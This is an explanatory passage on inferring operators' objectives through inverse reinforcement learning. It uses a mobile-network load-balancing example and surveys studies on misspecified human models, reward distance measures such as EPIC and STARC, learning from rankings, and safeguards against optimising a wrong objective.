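The analyst can also learn how people choose by giving them tasks with known goals. Shah and colleagues tested this on 12 kinds of simulated people. Some planned perfectly, while others planned only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the chance that a move would fail. Half of the 12 also chose partly at random. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn how these people plan, then used it to infer their rewards in new tasks. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a planner could earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over all 12.

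| How the software modeled the person | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned without known goals, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Assumed softmax choices | 79.7% |
| Assumed perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Learned without known goals or a starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. That version of the software found a combination of goals and habits that reproduced the simulated people's behavior, but the goals were useless. It was still the best at predicting what the simulated people would do in new grids. For those who planned perfectly, it predicted 72 percent of their actions correctly, compared with 64 percent for the next best version.

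The neural network planned imprecisely, which reduced the gains from learning. For people who planned perfectly, software that calculated their plans exactly earned 98 percent of the maximum, while the versions that learned how people plan earned about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases, at least with the networks available in 2019. The method also used 7,000 examples with known goals, far more than any operator could collect from its engineers.

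A smaller exercise could still be useful if the analyst wants to check a particular belief. Suppose that an operator asks the engineer to configure our cell for a stated objective with w = 0.4, and the engineer picks medium. If d is the level of dropped calls the engineer expects at the high setting, then

14 − 5 × 0.4 ≥ 16 − 0.4d, so d ≥ 10

The analyst knows that the engineer expects the high setting to drop at least 1% of calls. Given that belief, the engineer's real choice of the medium setting no longer rules out w = 0.4. This inference works only if engineers make the same mistakes in the exercise as on the live network. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, because people may use different shortcuts for different tasks.

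### Evidence about how the engineer decided

Operators can also look at the information behind a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is betting as if he has the one hand that could beat it. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but someone who could see which information Alice used would know which goal she had.

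A company may have evidence of what an engineer believed, such as a record of which reports they opened before making a change or a prediction recorded in a ticket. The analyst could also ask the engineer what they expected, preferably before the results come in. These methods rely on assumptions too, such as that the engineer read the reports they opened and wrote down what they really thought. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly point out that a variable labeled as Alice's chance of winning is informative only if the label is accurate.

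### Small errors in the behavior model

No analyst will have a perfect model of how engineers choose, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct weights. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that it may not. When actions can take any value in a range, as a power level might, they can construct, for any model and any set of observed choices, a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but for whom the squared error in the inferred weights is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions that appear in the data, so Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely to arise in practice.

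They also prove a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how much the person's choice probabilities differ from the model's, averaged over the states the person visits. The number c measures how sharply the logarithm of each choice probability curves downward as the weights change. The result requires c to be positive for both the person and the model. Roughly, an option that becomes less attractive as a weight increases must not become attractive again as it increases further. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where this condition fails. A one-off softmax choice like ours meets it if the weights stay within fixed limits.

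In the load-balancing example, small errors in belief do cause small errors in w. If the engineer expects high to drop 0.92% of calls instead of the true 0.90%, the softmax estimate of w is 0.42 instead of 0.40. Expecting 1.0% gives an estimate of 0.50, and expecting 1.1% gives the earlier 0.58.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and in a spacecraft-landing game. Ten people played the game, and many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then tried to infer where the players were aiming to land. When they assumed nearly perfect play, the inferred location was far from the real target. The error shrank steadily as they made the assumed behavior more like that of the real players. This is the best evidence here that a better behavior model makes inference more accurate with real people, though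 each experiment involved only one unknown number.

The guarantee is weaker for choices with lasting effects. When an engineer has false beliefs about transition probabilities, Hong and colleagues' bound on the resulting divergence is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. That term is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. If the engineer plans far ahead, even a slight misunderstanding of how congestion spreads could therefore make the bound too loose to be informative.

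### Errors in the discount factor and transition probabilities

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about these errors. It measures the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where a small distance means that optimizing one also does well by the other. If the analyst has the discount factor or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong, they cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions. This applies to the optimal, softmax and maximum causal entropy models, and probably to most others. The paper also criticizes Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, and for not examining how often their condition on c holds.

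The congested cell from earlier shows how both results can be correct. Retuning costs the engineer 1 point and restores normal service, while leaving the cell alone costs 2 points a week. The engineer's discount factor is 0.9, but the analyst assumes 0.91. If the analyst knows that retuning costs 1 point, the inferred cost of leaving the cell alone is 1.99 points, very close to the true value of 2.

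If the analyst knows neither cost, then a cost of 201 points for retuning and 19.99 for leaving the cell alone fits the same choices equally well. Suppose that software adopts these costs and uses the engineer's true discount factor:

retune now: −201

never retune: −19.99 / (1 − 0.9) = −199.9

The software would leave the cell congested forever, although the engineer retunes it 85 percent of the time.

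This mistake is possible only because potential shaping allows penalties of any size. An operator would not believe that retuning a cell is ten times as bad as a week of congestion. Ruling out such values largely protects an analyst against small errors in the discount factor. Large errors distort the inferred objective even when the analyst restricts the form of the reward function, as Rust's myopic estimates for Harold Zurcher showed.

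The same paper proves that small errors in the observed choice frequencies can also lead to a very different reward function. This result is less worrying for an operator because the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between their options. If an engineer barely cares whether a cell is on low or medium, a few unusual choices can reverse the inferred order, but the two settings are almost equally good by the engineer's own score.

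Mistakes about which options were available can be more serious. The paper cites 2020 work by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who found that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic for the inference. One example is the engineer who didn't mind dropped calls at all, but whose software didn't support the high setting.

### Learning from ranked examples

The analyst can also ask engineers to compare results instead of relying only on the settings they chose. Suppose our mistaken engineer sees the results of one week on medium, with 14 Mbit/s and 5 tenths of a percent of calls dropped, and one week on high, with 16 Mbit/s and 9 tenths. With w = 0.4, the engineer should prefer the second week, and the analyst can infer from this preference that w is at most 1/2. When the analyst used the choice of medium as evidence, the engineer's false belief led to the opposite conclusion. That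 belief doesn't affect the comparison because the engineer can see how many calls each setting dropped.

This method works even if nobody chose well. Two bad weeks are informative if someone can say which was worse. The engineer doesn't need to say by how much, whereas Poiani and colleagues need a limit on each less skilled expert's regret.

*Communication Load Balancing via Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 study by researchers at Samsung, applied this idea to a simulated mobile network with seven base stations. The researchers let a controller choose load-balancing settings at random every hour and recorded 100 runs for each pattern of traffic. They ranked the runs from worst to best and trained a neural network to score the state of the network. Its inputs were the number of active phones, the average throughput and the share of radio capacity in use at each of four cells.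 A run's total is the sum of its scores, and training makes the following probability as high as possible for pairs in which run B ranks above run A:

P(B ranks above A) = exp(total of B) / (exp(total of A) + exp(total of B))

This is the softmax formula again, with two runs as the options and β set to 1.

Because 100 runs are few for a neural network, the researchers also compared shorter samples taken from the runs. An earlier method, T-REX, takes a continuous stretch from each run and assumes that the stretch from the better run is better. This assumption often fails in a mobile network because traffic rises and falls over the day, so a quiet night in a bad run can look better than a busy evening in a good one. With this sampling, 35 percent of the pairs were in the wrong order. The researchers instead picked a random set of hours and used the same hours from both runs, which reduced the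 share to about 15 percent.

They trained the network on the worst 70 runs and tested it on the best 30. The table shows the correlation between the learned score and the score used to rank the runs, for the two traffic patterns where they report it.

| Traffic pattern | Method | Worst 70 runs | Best 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T-REX | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 1 | Same hours from both runs | 0.94 | 0.94 |
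| 4 | T-REX | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 4 | Same hours from both runs | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Both methods accurately scored the runs they had trained on, but T-REX was much less reliable on runs better than any in its training data. An operator that wants to improve on its engineers' choices needs reliable scores for those better runs.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a controller that maximized the learned score. They measured the throughput of the slowest cell, averaged over time. The new controller raised this throughput by 33 to 42 percent over the random runs in three of four traffic patterns and by 6 percent in the fourth. The improvement over a controller trained using T-REX ranged from less than 1 percent to 17 percent.

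These results show that the method can recover a score from a ranking of poor examples, but not that it can recover an engineer's objective. A random controller produced the examples, so their flaws didn't come from an engineer's mistaken beliefs. The researchers had no experts available to compare the examples, so they ranked them with a formula that combines several performance indicators. The formula always gives the same result for the same example, and it defines the score that the network was supposed to learn.

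Engineers would be less consistent. If the engineer with w = 0.4 ranks results by softmax with β = 1, they will prefer the week on high to the week on medium only 60 percent of the time, so the analyst would need many comparisons. Comparing whole weeks across many indicators is also harder than comparing two numbers, and engineers may develop shortcuts, such as judging a week by its worst hour. The analyst would again mistake these systematic errors for preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to rankings as much as to choices, because ranking is also a behavior. To learn from rankings, the analyst has to assume that engineers can recognize a better result, which is at least easier to believe than that they always know in advance how to produce it.

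## Whether the inferred objective is what engineers want

After allowing for mistakes as well as possible, an analyst has a set of weights, or a range of them. Whether these match what the engineers want depends on what counts as a match. The table gives five possible meanings of "match", with a test for each.

| The inferred objective matches if it… | Test |
|---|---|
| predicts the engineers' choices | Compare its predictions with choices left out of the fit |
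| ranks options correctly under new conditions | Compare its ranking with the engineers' own after an upgrade or at a new kind of site |
| gives good results when software maximizes it | Measure the regret of the software's choices by the engineers' true objective |
| has the engineers' approval on reflection | Show engineers the weights and their consequences, and give them time to object |
| serves the employer and the users | Compare its trade-offs with what the company would pay and what users experience |

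### Passing one test and failing the next

Suppose the engineer's true weight on dropped calls is w = 1 and the analyst infers 0.5. Both values make medium the best setting in the original load-balancing cell, so the inferred objective predicts the engineer's choice in every cell like it. The smaller of the two software upgrades cuts dropped calls at the high setting to 8 tenths of a percent. High then ranks first under the inferred objective, with 12 points against 11.5 for medium, but the engineer still ranks medium first, with 9 points against 8 for high.

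If the analyst had inferred exactly 1, the ranking would be right both before and after the upgrade, but maximizing the score could still go wrong. Suppose each tenth of a percent of dropped calls above 12 matters five times as much to the engineer, because customers start to leave. No setting so far has gone above 11, so the record contains no evidence of this. Software that controls more parameters then finds a setting with 40 Mbit/s of throughput and 30 tenths of a percent of dropped calls. This setting scores 40 − 30 = 10 by the inferred objective, which beats medium's 9, but it scores 40 − 12 − 5 × 18 = −62 by the engineer's.

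Software that has no regret by the engineer's true objective may still pursue something the engineer would reject on reflection. Perhaps w is 1 only because this engineer has to answer every complaint about a dropped call. After seeing how much that weight reduces throughput, the engineer might decide that 0.3 is right for the network, in which case the high setting would be best in the original cell. Even then, the engineer may keep choosing as if the weight were 1 for as long as the complaints continue.

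An engineer's considered view can also differ from the employer's. The engineer who reserved 90 GB of memory to prevent a rare crash might believe this is right, although the company would rather accept the crash. Users may want something different from both. For example, every engineer and manager at an operator might approve of raising average throughput by favoring crowded city cells, but its rural customers would be worse off.

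### Measuring the distance between reward functions

In a simulation, researchers know the true reward function and can measure how far the inferred one is from it. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other is misleading, because doubling every reward changes all the numbers without changing any decision, and potential shaping can do the same. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that if all the rewards are tiny, a reward function and its negative are numerically close even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

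Researchers have more often tested inferred rewards by training software on them and watching what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this takes a lot of computation and that a failure of training can be mistaken for a fault in the rewards. The test can also miss errors. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the software has learned the order A, C, B, it will choose A and look correct. When A becomes unavailable, it will choose C, the user's least favorite.

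Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC that needs no training. The first step adjusts each reward function to remove the effect of shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + average of [γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)]

Here s′ is the state that follows action a in state s, and the average is taken over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. Changing a state's potential changes the first term and the average by opposite amounts, so the changes cancel. The second step finds the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen collection of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 if the reward functions differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, and 1 if they are perfectly opposed.

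STARC is a family of distances that also take account of the transition probabilities in a particular environment. In one version, the adjustment is

C(s, a) = r(s, a) − V(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V(s) is the expected total from state s under some fixed reference policy. The result is how much better or worse action a is than what that policy does on average. The remaining steps divide each adjusted function by its overall size and measure the distance between the two.

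The congested cell illustrates the difference. Its original rewards were −1 for retuning and −2 for leaving the cell alone, and the shaped ones were −6 and −2.5. With a reference policy that retunes half the time, the adjusted values are:

| | Retune | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade, original rewards | 1.73 | −1.73 |
| Before the upgrade, shaped rewards | 1.73 | −1.73 |
| After the upgrade, original rewards | 0.50 | −0.50 |
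| After the upgrade, shaped rewards | −1.75 | 1.75 |

Before the upgrade, the STARC distance is 0, and the two reward functions rank every policy the same way. After the upgrade, they rank policies in exactly the opposite order, and the distance is at its maximum. If all transitions count equally, the EPIC distance is 0.50 in both cases because its formula contains no transition probabilities. An operator worried about an upgrade should therefore use STARC with the transition probabilities expected afterward.

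A distance is useful only if it limits how much can go wrong. Suppose software replaces one policy with another that the inferred rewards rate at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues prove that the true loss is at most

U × (best possible true total − worst possible true total) × distance

where U is a constant for the environment. They also prove that some replacement of this kind loses at least a smaller constant times the same product. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

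For EPIC, Gleave and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the loss, 16K × (size of the true rewards) × distance / (1 − γ), where K is larger when the chosen transitions poorly represent those that the policies produce. This limit can be very loose. For the congested cell, with K = 8 and γ = 0.9, an EPIC distance of 0.01 guarantees only that the loss is at most 14 points, out of a possible 19. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments and found that actual regret had a correlation of 0.86 with a STARC distance and 0.78 with EPIC.

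### What these distances require

The choice of transitions used to compare two reward functions can hide a serious error. Gleave and colleagues simulated a maze in which a point moves around a wall to a goal. They built a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true one except near a spot far from the usual path, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Software trained on the true rewards scored −5.2, while software trained on Mirage scored −30.4. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions was only 0.00005 when measured on an expert's movements, which stayed away from that spot, but 0.397 when measured on a mixture of expert and random movements.

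Configuration records resemble the expert's movements, because engineers avoid most possible settings. A distance measured on those records could be close to zero no matter how wrong the objective is for the settings they avoid. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward function gives inaccurate values outside its training data, so if unobserved transitions are added, the distance may partly measure noise.

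In the maze, too, a method imitated well but learned a bad objective. Two versions of AIRL, the adversarial method described earlier, produced imitating programs that scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as programs trained on the true rewards. But programs trained from scratch on the rewards AIRL had learned scored −27.3 and −30.7.

The greater obstacle is that nobody has the engineers' true reward function to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest inferring the rewards by several methods and trusting the largest group of similar answers. But agreement is weak evidence if all the methods used the same incomplete list of features. An operator could more safely use these distances for questions that don't involve the true rewards, such as whether the objectives inferred for two markets differ or whether one market's objective has changed since last year.

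### The inferred objective at Dow

Without a true objective to compare with, an analyst can ask the people who made the decisions. Dixit and colleagues did this with an expert planner at Dow. At the plant, a run of batches of one product is a campaign, and a pass through all eight products is a cycle. After an earlier interview with a planner, Dixit and colleagues modeled the planners' objective as a weighted sum of seven costs:

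- the cost of holding inventory
- inventory below the desired range at the start of a campaign
- inventory above that range at the start
- inventory below the desired range at the end of a campaign
- inventory above that range at the end
- cycles that are too short or too long
- gaps in production

They scaled the costs beforehand so that the inferred weights would be comparable. They kept 20 of the 70 plans for testing. On these, a model with only the cost of holding inventory predicted much lower stocks than the planners had kept. Adding the four costs for leaving the desired ranges made the predictions more accurate, and adding the last two costs improved them again. In the full model, the cost of holding inventory received a weight of zero, and falling below a desired range received a much larger weight than exceeding it.

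Dixit and colleagues also fitted a version whose weights could change every 50 periods of the 200-period plan, and another whose weights could differ between products as well. They drew 11 hypotheses from all these results, and the planner judged them.

| Hypothesis | Planner's verdict |
|---|---|
| Planners do not directly consider the cost of holding inventory | True |
| Avoiding too little stock matters more than avoiding too much | True |
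| Inventory at the end of a campaign matters more than at the start | False |
| Consistent cycle lengths are important | True |
| Planners strongly want to reduce downtime | True |
| Planners carefully balance production gaps against inventory targets | False |
| Planners focus more on the earlier periods | True |
| Avoiding low inventory matters more in the earlier periods | True |
| Consistent cycle lengths matter more in the later periods | True |
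| Inventory at the start of a campaign matters more than at the end | True |
| Planners focus on some products more than others | True |

The planner gave reasons that could not be inferred from the weights. Planners never calculate the cost of holding inventory, but they care about it and control it by keeping stocks within the desired ranges. Inventory at the start of a campaign deserves more attention because planners will have more chances to revise the plan before the campaign ends. They vary cycle length in the early periods to fill current orders, but keep it consistent in the later ones to protect against uncertain demand.

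The model with constant weights predicted plans better than the simpler models but put start and end inventory in the wrong order. When the weights could vary over time, the order reversed and matched the planner's. Dixit and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that constant weights have to fit all 200 periods, including the later ones, where planners take less care.

### How much the interview establishes

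The two rejections are probably the most valuable part of the interview, because they show that the planner was not just agreeing with everything. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would accept nine or more of the 11 hypotheses only 3 percent of the time. But many of these hypotheses would sound reasonable at almost any factory, and a planner with an 80 percent chance of accepting each one would accept nine or more about 62 percent of the time.

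The verdicts were not fully independent either. Two of the hypotheses are opposites, so rejecting one nearly settles the other. A planner at Dow had helped draw up the list of costs, so a planner there was likely to find those costs important. Dixit and colleagues also say the feedback helped them refine the model, so some of the agreement may come from what the planner had already told them.

The hypotheses also describe directions and rankings rather than the sizes of the weights. A planner who thinks shortages matter more than surpluses would presumably agree with the hypothesis whether the inferred ratio was 2 or 50, but software that uses the weights would behave very differently at those two ratios. Dixit and colleagues never learned whether the inferred ranking across products was right.

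Only one planner judged the results, although several had written the plans. That planner was asked how planners work, not whether software should pursue the same goal. For example, the zero weight on holding inventory accurately describes the planners' habits, but software that used it would not favor lower stock levels within the desired ranges. If storage became more expensive and nobody updated those ranges, Dow would lose money.

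A more demanding interview would use pairs of plans that the inferred weights and some rival weights rank differently. Several planners could separately choose the better plan in each pair before seeing any weights. Their choices would provide evidence about the size of each weight and show where the planners disagree.

### When experts follow a rule

The list of costs at Dow did not include rules of thumb, and leaving out a rule can make the inferred weights badly wrong. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a companion method that includes them. The analyst writes each candidate rule as a logical statement, such as "this plant makes at most five products". A plan gets a bonus for obeying the rule, and the method infers the size of the bonus along with the weights. A large bonus makes the rule almost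 strict, and a bonus of zero means the rule has no effect.

In one test, a simulated planner divided 15 products among three plants to maximize total return, but never made more than five products at one plant. The analyst's model included total return and two other goals that the planner did not have. With rules in the model, the inferred weights were 48.8 for total return and 1 for each of the other goals, and obeying the five-product limit earned a large bonus at every plant. Without rules, all three weights were 1.

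An analyst who saw three equal weights might conclude that the planner valued the three goals equally, when two of them didn't matter. Minimizing regret favors small weights when no weights can explain the plans. A missing rule can distort the inferred objective much as a missing constraint can.

Holani and colleagues also applied the method to real delivery routes from Amazon, using 6,112 to fit the model and 3,072 to test it. Drivers usually finish one group of related zones before they start on another. On a score where 0 is a perfect prediction, a model based on distance alone scored 0.0633. Inferring the cost of travel between each pair of zones lowered the score to 0.0571, and adding two rules about grouping zones lowered it further to 0.0533.

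This is good evidence that drivers group zones, but it doesn't show that they want to. The order in which a warehouse loads the van could produce the same routes, and Holani and colleagues did not interview any drivers. If the loading order caused the grouping and later changed, software that rewarded grouping would keep grouping zones when there was no longer a reason to.

### Treating a written objective as evidence

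An operator could instead ask engineers to write down their objective, but people forget things when they do this. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot works well when she tests it on dirt and grass, but it then reaches lava, which she never thought about, and drives into it.

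Their remedy is to treat the written reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. They assume that designers tend to write down rewards that produce good behavior in the environment they have in mind:

P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true total earned by following the written weights in that environment)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β represents how good the designer is at this task. Combining the formula with a prior gives a probability for each possible set of true weights, as in Bayesian IRL. Alice tested the robot where there was no lava, so she would have written the same rewards whether or not lava was harmful. The robot should therefore consider both possibilities.

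We can apply this to an engineer who writes down w = 1 after checking that it gives the right setting in the original load-balancing cell. Suppose that 0.2, 1 and 2 are the only weights the engineer could have written and the only ones that could be true. In that cell they lead to the high, medium and low settings respectively, so writing down 1 has the same result as choosing medium. With β = 1 and equal prior probabilities, the three weights therefore have probabilities of 27, 63 and 10 percent, the same as after watching the engineer choose medium once. For the written weight to be stronger evidence, the engineer would have to check it in cells with different trade-offs.

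Quantities that the written objective omits need the same treatment. Suppose new software offers a setting that increases throughput but delays emergency calls. Leaving the delay out of the objective gives it a weight of zero. But if none of the settings the engineer tested delayed emergency calls, any other weight would have led to the same choices, so the zero is not evidence that the engineer doesn't mind the delay.

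Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated grids. The software sampled possible reward functions and looked for the route that scored best under the least favorable of them. It crossed lava less often than software that directly optimized the written rewards, even when it could detect terrain only through 50 noisy measurements and the designer had no label for lava. It did less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because this could make lava look like a target. The designers in these tests were simulated and made no systematic mistakes. The method also makes software avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones.

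Engineers may find it easier to write a separate objective for each kind of site. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to write a separate reward function for each of several simulated environments, then treated each one as evidence about a single underlying reward function. On average, this took people 51 percent less time than writing one reward function for all the environments, and the inferred reward function had 70 percent less regret in new environments. The method helped most when each environment involved only some of the relevant features, which is often true of cell sites. In the grid part of the study, however, participants were trying to reproduce a path the researchers had shown them, so they already knew what the right behavior looked like.

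### Beyond the settings engineers have tried

The setting with 40 Mbit/s and 3% dropped calls is an example of what can happen when software tries settings outside the range engineers have explored. The inferred weight was correct within that range but badly wrong outside it. Software that searches for the highest score will tend to find settings whose scores are overestimated, because the overestimate makes them more likely to be chosen.

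The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose all the untried settings are worth 9 points, and the software's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. With 10 settings to choose from, the software will overestimate the one that looks best by 4.6 points on average. The average overestimate rises to 7.5 points with 100 settings and 9.7 with 1,000. These errors can come from the weights or from the predicted effects of a setting, and nobody has data to check either.

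Omitted features also become more dangerous when software maximizes the inferred objective. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who showed that maximizing an objective that leaves out relevant features can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a network's settings affect how fast phones use their batteries, but the inferred objective leaves this out. Engineers who configure the network themselves may notice the problem and avoid the worst settings. Software that maximizes the objective will choose settings that give slightly more throughput, however fast they drain batteries.

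An operator can prevent much of this by restricting the software to the range of settings that engineers have already used in similar places. This also rules out improvements that nobody has found. An operator that wants those improvements needs some way to gradually try settings outside that range.

### Candidate objectives, questions and staged trials

One safeguard is to keep every weight that fits the record. In the load-balancing example, high is the better setting for every w from 1/3 to 4/3 after the larger software upgrade, so the program can switch to it. After the smaller upgrade, switching could gain 1 point or lose 2, depending on w, so a cautious program would stay on medium. Measuring gains from the current setting matters because worst-case planning depends on its reference point, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found.

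*Conformal Inverse Optimization* (2024) develops this approach for larger problems. The method learns a set of possible objectives from past decisions and recommends the decision whose worst result across the set is best. The paper proves limits on how much worse than optimal the recommendation can be, under both the true objective and the decision maker's perceived objective. The proof covers objectives that are linear in the unknown weights, and finding the recommendation takes more computation than ordinary optimization.

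Keeping several candidates prevents a bad change only if at least one of them scores that change as a loss. Moving from medium to the setting with 40 Mbit/s gains 26 − 25w points. The cautious program would refuse this move because the gain is negative for the largest candidate weights. If that setting delivered 60 Mbit/s, the gain would be at least 12 points for every candidate, and the program would accept, even though the engineer's true score would be −42. To catch this error, the set would have to include objectives in which dropped calls matter more as they become more frequent.

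Asking engineers questions can settle what the record leaves open. After the smaller upgrade, the software could ask whether 2 Mbit/s is worth dropping another 0.3% of calls, because the answer determines which setting is better. For a setting far outside the usual range, a blunt question may be the most useful, such as whether dropping 3% of calls could ever be acceptable. An engineer can answer that without knowing any weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be essential.

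When engineers don't know the answer either, the operator can try the setting in stages. The software might first go slightly beyond the usual range, to 1.3% dropped calls on one cell, and go further only if the result is acceptable. The operator can't use the inferred objective to judge the result, because it would count the disastrous setting as a success, with 10 points against 9. Instead, the operator should look at complaints, indicators that the objective leaves out, and the opinion of the engineers responsible for the cell.

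Small trials can still miss some kinds of harm. A setting that works on one cell may overload neighboring cells when they all use it, so a later stage should change a whole cluster at once. Customers who are unhappy with the service may not leave until their contracts end. To detect these losses, the operator would have to keep some comparable areas on the old settings for a year or more and compare how many customers leave there with how many leave in areas on the new settings.
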